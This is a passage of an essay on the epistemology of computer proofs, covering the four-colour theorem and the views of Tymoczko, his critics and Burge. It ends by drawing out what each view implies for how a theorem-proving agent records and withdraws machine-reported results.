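Philosophers began to argue about computer proofs long before AI wrote any. The four-colour theorem states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to well over a thousand cases. A computer then checked the cases, which was more work than any person could do by hand.

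Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can read it through and check it. Appel and Haken's argument has a gap that only the computer's result fills, and in his view our reason to believe that result is empirical, as with an experiment. He told a story about Martian mathematicians, one of whom, Simon, is so brilliant that the others start to accept his results without seeing proofs, and "Simon says" becomes a normal step in their arguments. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

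Critics soon replied that ordinary mathematics has the same empirical element. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that anyone who relies on a long calculation done by hand also assumes that whoever did it made no mistakes. Paul Teller objected that surveyability concerns how we check proofs and is not part of what makes something a proof.

Tyler Burge went further in 1998 and argued that someone who accepts a theorem from a computer need not rely on empirical evidence. In his view, we are entitled to accept what we understand and what others present to us as true, unless we have a stronger reason not to. We need our eyes to read a display, but reading it only gives us access to the message and is not part of our justification for believing it. He had argued earlier that memory works similarly. Somebody who reaches line 900 of a proof uses line 3 without adding the premise "my memory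 is reliable".

The two views suggest different designs for our agent. On Tymoczko's view, the agent would keep a record of every result that depends on a machine's report, much as Lean lists its axioms. On Burge's, it could write down A when A appears on the display, just as it does when its own subroutine proves A. The endless line of thesis advisors doesn't refute Burge, because he distinguishes being entitled to a belief from having knowledge. Each advisor may be entitled to accept the theorem from the previous one, but a hearer gains knowledge this way only if the source has it, and nobody in that line ever did the proof.

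Burge's entitlement also lapses when there is good reason for doubt, such as a reported fault in the prover's kernel. An agent that had written down A would then have to withdraw A and everything derived from it. PA has no rule for withdrawing a theorem, so the designers would still have to record where each theorem came from.
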